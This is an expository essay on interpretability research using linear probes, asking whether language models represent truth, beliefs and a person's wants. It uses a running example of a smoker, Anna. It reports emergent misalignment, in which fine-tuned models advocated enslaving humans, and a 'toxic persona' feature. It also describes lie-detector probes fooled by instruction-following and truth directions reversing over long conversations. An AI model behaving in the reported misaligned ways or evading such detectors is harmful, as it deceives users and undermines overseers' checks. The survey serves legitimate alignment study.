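Krestnikov measured what networks write, not how they compute it. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note that networks that do equally well on their training data may compute their answers differently, and may then behave differently on new cases. A model that predicts Anna's smoking on Fridays may also represent her wish to quit, or it may have learned only her habits. To find out, researchers examine the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Most of this work concerns facts rather than wants, because people can check facts.

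### Alice's answers and Bob's

Each layer of a language model turns every token into a list of thousands of numbers, its activations. A *linear probe* is a formula that reads one piece of information from that list:

s = w·h + b,

where h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights, b is a constant and s is the probe's score. Researchers fit w and b to labelled examples, such as statements they know to be true or false, and then test the probe on new ones. The formula only multiplies and adds, so it can do little reasoning of its own. A good score suggests that the information was already in the activations in an easily readable form. The weights also define a direction in the space of activations. Researchers can push the activations along that direction and see whether the model's answers change, which they call *steering*.

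One experiment with probes comes close to the question about Anna. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 96 language models on 12 sets of questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. For example, if Bob's error is to add one to the first digit of every sum, a model asked for 23 + 14 should answer 37 for Alice and 47 for Bob.

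The researchers fitted probes on Alice's questions and applied them to Bob's. In the middle layers, the probes usually identified the right answer, even though the model then gave Bob's wrong one. In the later layers, the probes were more likely to match the wrong answer.

The usual measure of a probe is its AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts. For example, if the model's own answers scored 0.9 for Alice and 0.3 for Bob, this probe would score about 0.83 for Bob. On questions harder than those used to fit the probe, it recovered 75%.

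This is good evidence that a network can produce a systematic error while representing the right answer, and that a probe can act as a translator rather than a simulator. But the models had learned from Alice as well as Bob, so compressing their training data requires both the correct rule and Bob's departure from it, with the names showing which one applies. Anna's messages include no comparable examples from a version of her who never lapses. The closest substitute is what she writes on Mondays, and somebody has to decide that those are the messages to trust.

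The researchers also knew which answers were right when they fitted the probe. If they had labelled Bob's answers as correct and fitted it on his questions, the same method would probably have found a direction for Bob's answers.

### What else a probe can pick up

*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) studies mistakes that were not deliberately induced. When a model gave a wrong sum, a probe could often recover the first digit of the correct sum from the model's activations. The probe was accurate only in deeper layers, which suggests that it wasn't doing the addition itself from the two numbers in the question. If it had been, it should have worked wherever those numbers were readable. The paper does not conclude, however, that the model has a clean representation of the right answer.

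A probe can also learn something that only correlates with truth in its training examples. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tests for this by having three models play 15 characters who reject basic facts, including a flat-earther, a medieval physician and a loyal Party member from Orwell's *1984*. The same models also answered each question as an ordinary assistant. The paper uses the resulting 8,916 answers to test eight earlier probes and a new one of its own.

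The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B with some of these probes. In the middle column, both the true and false answers follow the instruction to play the character, so a probe can't score well just by detecting the instruction.

| What the probe learned from | Each answer after its own instruction | Both answers after the character's instruction | True answers break a formatting rule |
|---|---|---|---|
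| Simple true and false facts | 0.899 | 0.885 | 0.105 |
| Facts after instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.170 |
| The model's reply to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 0.141 |
| About 130,000 truthful and dishonest replies | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.032 |
| New probe: facts, plus orders to answer wrongly | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 |

The last column shows results on questions such as 7 + 6, with an instruction to put the answer in square brackets. The right answer, 13, is in round brackets, and the wrong answer, 11, is in square ones. The four earlier probes in the table nearly always scored the wrong answer as more truthful. In their training data, true answers had usually been the ones that followed instructions, so the probes had learned to detect instruction-following along with truth.

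The new probe avoids this because its training data include questions where the instructions call for a wrong answer. It may still rely on some other correlate of truth that nobody has thought to test. On another model, Google's Gemma 4, the "Did you lie?" probe was nearly perfect on all three of the researchers' tests for such correlates but scored only 0.171 when both answers followed the character's instruction.

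The same problem would be harder to solve with a probe for wants. What Anna wants usually matches what she says she wants, what her sister approves of and what sounds sensible. To separate these, a researcher would need examples in which they differ, with correct labels for what she wants. Those labels would rest on a normative assumption, whereas von Klinski and colleagues could use astronomy to label the flat-earther's answers. They also discarded every question that the ordinary assistant got wrong, so their results don't cover errors that the assistant shares with the people it learned from.

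The direction also depends on how the examples are worded. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, built directions for whether a model recognises that somebody is testing it, using 36 combinations of wording around identical tasks. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are unrelated. Changing the tasks left the direction almost unchanged, with a cosine of 0.9995, but changing the wording reduced it to 0.37. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, and Noël did not study truth or values. But researchers use the same method to find directions for truthfulness, so a direction built from one way of saying "Anna wants" might partly reflect that phrase.

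### Truth and what a speaker believes

To separate Anna's errors from her wants, a model has to represent her point of view without adopting it. Models can do something like this with beliefs. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026), models played historical figures such as Darwin. The researchers wrote false statements that people in each figure's era accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves, and false statements on the same topics that those people would have rejected.

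When Llama 3.3 70B played a character, its writing changed, but a truth probe's readings of its activations changed little. Another probe distinguished false statements that Darwin would have accepted from other false statements, using a direction almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). The model's activations therefore contained readable information about what Darwin would have accepted, separate from the information about what is true.

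The separation is less reliable in a long conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) fitted a "factuality" direction in the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3. They then told the model that it was opposite day and gave it a few examples of reversed answers. Afterwards, false answers scored as more factual than true ones. A direction for ethics, fitted to yes-or-no moral questions, reversed in the same way.

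Lampinen and colleagues suspected that these directions represented the expected answer rather than facts or ethics, so they refitted the factuality direction using opposite-day examples as well. The new direction stayed stable for general science questions but still reversed for questions about the topic of a conversation. After a long exchange about whether the model was conscious, for example, answers that had previously scored as false now scored as true. Replaying a script that the model had not written had the same effect, while a science fiction story presented as fiction had a much weaker one.

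These findings don't necessarily conflict with those of Sturgeon and colleagues, who scored separate statements placed in the user's part of the conversation. Von Klinski and colleagues object that this method leaves it unclear whether the model would have made the statements itself. Long conversations are the more worrying case for Anna's assistant. A direction that correctly indicates at seven o'clock that she wants to quit might indicate the opposite by midnight, after she has spent the evening arguing that one cigarette won't matter.

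Researchers have also looked for the beliefs of characters in stories. In a typical test, someone moves an object while the main character is away, so the character returns with a false belief about where it is. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that linear probes on two 7-billion-parameter models could read both the character's belief and that of an all-knowing observer, though the models tended to represent the observer's belief more clearly. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that steering the models along the directions the probes found changed their answers, even on tasks the probes hadn't been fitted to. It adds that changes of wording that shouldn't matter can shift the representation of another person's belief.

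A representation of beliefs would help an assistant work out why Ben ate the cake, since he may have thought it was sugar-free. But beliefs are only one part of his planner, and these studies don't test whether the models represent what a character wants separately from what the character does.

### Why prediction might produce a truth direction

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) explains how training on prediction alone could produce a direction for truth. The explanation starts from the fact that false statements tend to occur together. In a collection of news articles, about 2.1% of the events that annotators could classify with certainty hadn't happened. If these were spread at random, 0.044% of pairs of events from the same article would consist of two that hadn't happened, but the actual figure was 0.09%.

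A predictor can use this clustering. Suppose a text states two facts, which are both true with probability ρ and otherwise both random errors. A predictor that has memorised the facts can check the first and adjust its confidence about the second. When there are many possible wrong answers, this saves H(ρ) bits on the second fact, where H is the formula from the example of 10,000 choices. The saving is about 0.47 bits if 90% of texts are true, and one bit if half are.

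The researchers trained a small transformer on artificial text of this kind, in which 99% of the examples were true. It memorised the facts within about 1,000 training steps. A probe could separate true from false examples only after about 7,500 steps, and at about the same time the network became less confident of the right answer after a false statement. Larger models also react to false statements. Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters assigned the correct answer about 4.5 times less probability after two false sentences than after two true ones. Steering it towards the "true" side tended to raise that probability again.

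In the artificial text, however, "true" means only the answer that usually goes with a subject, and the errors are random. If most texts repeated the same misconception, it would be the usual answer, and the network would probably represent it as true. Ravfogel and colleagues also present their mechanism as one way a truth direction could form, not necessarily the way it forms in large models.

Anna's messages may cluster in a similar way. If resolute remarks tend to follow resolute remarks, and excuses tend to follow excuses, a predictor can save bits by tracking her mood. It would then represent two states of Anna, but it could save those bits without representing which state, if either, matches what she wants on reflection.

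### Characters and the good/bad direction

Predictors track what kind of person a text comes from, and mood is a small example of this. A *persona* is a character that a model can represent and imitate, such as a chatbot's helpful assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) links the assistant persona to a direction in the model's activations, and reports that certain prompts and even some ordinary conversations can move a model away from the assistant end of that direction.

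Personas are also part of the main explanation of *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. In the original case, models fine-tuned to write insecure computer code began advocating the enslavement of humans. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. One feature, for a "toxic persona", was active in every misaligned model in the study, and steering along it could increase or reduce the misalignment.

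In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues repeated this analysis on four other models and looked for where the features came from. In Gemma 3, turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers 62% of the time, whereas fine-tuning on harmful advice had produced at most 35%. Turning up random features had almost no effect. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated the important features and found recurring stories about villains, domination and the abuse of power, which suggests that the models learned about villains by predicting stories about them.

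Some researchers go further and propose a single direction for good and bad. Soligo and colleagues had reported in 2025 that models misaligned by different kinds of bad advice have very similar directions for misalignment, with cosines mostly above 0.8. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, compared a wider range of training data:

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine |
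|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen 2.5 | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo 3.1 | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and the same content as computer code | Qwen 2.5 | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo 3.1 | −0.04 |

The direction therefore depends heavily on the format of the training data. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on bad medical advice even made its behaviour worse. The top row is also odd for a moral direction, because the unpopular tastes include liking out-of-tune recorder solos. The two datasets may be alike in that the assistant gives answers people don't expect from an assistant.

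Li and colleagues could also predict where misalignment would appear. The retrained model tended to give more harmful answers to questions whose activations in the original model were closer to those of the bad training examples, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness. Models instructed to play an evil character showed no such pattern. Li and colleagues conclude that emergent misalignment isn't a complete switch to an evil persona. This is compatible with the steering results of Vetter and colleagues, who found several features that each produced a different kind of bad behaviour.

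Even a fully general direction for evil would reveal little about what Anna wants, because she doesn't intend harm as a villain does. When she buys cigarettes at the kiosk, she harms mainly herself, and against her own wishes. A model that rates cigarettes as bad because most writers do will rate them as equally bad for Anna and for a smoker who is happy to smoke.

### Does later training select a representation or build one?

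Von Klinski, Sturgeon, Lampinen and Li, with their colleagues, all studied models that developers had trained further to act as assistants, so most of these experiments did not test pure predictors. Their findings apply to a compression-optimal predictor only if this further training selects representations that the model had already formed by learning to predict.

*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) tests this most directly. The researchers extracted directions for character traits from a model at successive points in pretraining, when it only learns to predict text. Directions from early in pretraining still steered the finished assistant. They conclude that pretraining creates each persona and that later training "only tunes its volume", mostly during direct preference optimisation, which trains the model on pairs of better and worse answers.

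Other results suggest that later training can also change what a probe finds. Sturgeon and colleagues compared three ways of retraining Llama 3.3 70B, two involving a historical character and one involving emergent misalignment. They measured how far false statements moved on a scale where 0 is the average probe score for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. For the two historical methods, they used false statements that people in the character's era believed. For emergent misalignment, they used false claims that denied or endorsed historical atrocities. They also recorded how often the models defended a false claim when challenged, and how often they relied on it in later reasoning.

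| Retraining | Shift towards "true" | Defended the claim | Relied on it later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| A longer course of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The model trained on 300 answers spoke fluently as Darwin but usually gave up his mistakes when challenged, often while staying in character. The training seems to have selected a character the model already had. The truth direction changed more in the other two cases. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.82 after training on the 300 answers, but 0.40 after the longer character training and 0.58 after emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that role-play selects a persona, while emergent misalignment partly changes how the model represents the world. The difference remained when character training used as much data as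 emergent misalignment.

The form of the training data also affects the result. When Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned models on the villainous web documents they had found, the models did not reliably become misaligned. They did when fine-tuned on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same content. A model may therefore have a representation from pretraining that only some kinds of later training bring out.

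If a model has learned from prediction to represent what Anna wants, light training might be enough to make an assistant use that representation. But training on her ratings could equally select a representation of a pleasant tone, or alter the one of her wants. The experiments with personas show that training can select existing representations and can alter them, but they don't show which it would do to a representation of somebody's wants.

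### The model's own preferences

A separate line of research asks what the models themselves prefer. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues made 23 language models choose between pairs of outcomes. They then tried to explain each model's choices with a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. In the version they used, outcome A has an average utility μ_A with variance σ_A², and the model chooses A over B with probability

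Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, for example, the model should choose the better outcome 84% of the time. Utility functions fitted in this way predicted the choices of larger models more accurately. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models develop coherent value systems as they grow.

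A good fit doesn't show that a model contains anything like the fitted function. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) takes a related approach, combining a model's stated beliefs with its estimated utilities to tell factual mistakes from misaligned preferences. It finds that models fall short of maximising expected utility, and it acknowledges that choice-based methods can describe only behaviour, not the mechanism behind it. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that any other utilities could explain the same choices if paired with a different planner. The choices might also be consistent because the model is predicting what one consistent writer would choose.

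*Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (2026) looks for preferences in models' activations. The researchers estimated how much Gemma 3 and a 122-billion-parameter Qwen model preferred various tasks, in areas such as mathematics, coding and fiction, and fitted a probe to predict these estimates from the activations. They describe the resulting direction as evaluative, and they test this by checking whether it predicts choices among new tasks, whether it responds when the model's evaluation of a task changes, and whether steering along it changes what the model chooses.

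Such a direction would describe the assistant rather than Anna. An assistant might prefer writing fiction to solving equations, if "prefer" is the right word, but we couldn't infer from this whether it represents her wish to quit. A model might also represent her wish well and have no tendency to act on it.

### Probes for human values

Several studies probe for human values, usually as general categories. The most recent, *Model vs. User* (2026), uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's ten basic values, such as security, achievement and benevolence. The researchers fitted a probe that scores a model's activations on each value, using texts that people or other systems had already labelled. They then tracked the scores from turn to turn in a conversation to see how closely the model's values matched the user's.

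*GYROval* (2026) tests whether probes can read cultural values from four models along two scales, one from obedient to emancipative and the other from sacred to secular. The probes succeeded in all eight cases, with accuracies between 68.3% and 96.7%, but always guessing the more common label would have been right between 51.7% and 90.0% of the time. The highest accuracy came from a Gemma model on the obedience scale, where such guessing was already right 90% of the time. The probe got four more of the 60 items right. On the sacred–secular scale, the same model's probe got 18 more right than guessing would have.

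*BACH-V* (2026) used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to rate how relevant each token in a text was to a particular value. It then fitted a probe for each value to these ratings and checked that the probe responded more strongly to texts about that value than to texts about other values.

A probe that detects text about health does not necessarily detect that somebody wants to be healthy. Anna's message about nicotine patches, her excuse for buying cigarettes and a tobacco company's health warning all concern health. To detect what she wants, a probe would have to distinguish what she values from what she mentions and what she habitually does. The labels in these studies also come from people or other language models, so the probe will learn any misjudgement the labellers share.

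None of the studies described here has found a component that tracks a person's preferences, ignores that person's systematic errors and keeps working in unfamiliar situations. The experiments with Alice and Bob come closest to separating out errors, but they concern facts that the researchers knew rather than preferences. The value-probe studies concern what people value, but they don't test whether a probe still detects a value when somebody acts against it. When Anna is outside the kiosk on Friday evening, the model should predict that she will buy the cigarettes, and a probe for her wants should still show that she wants to quit.
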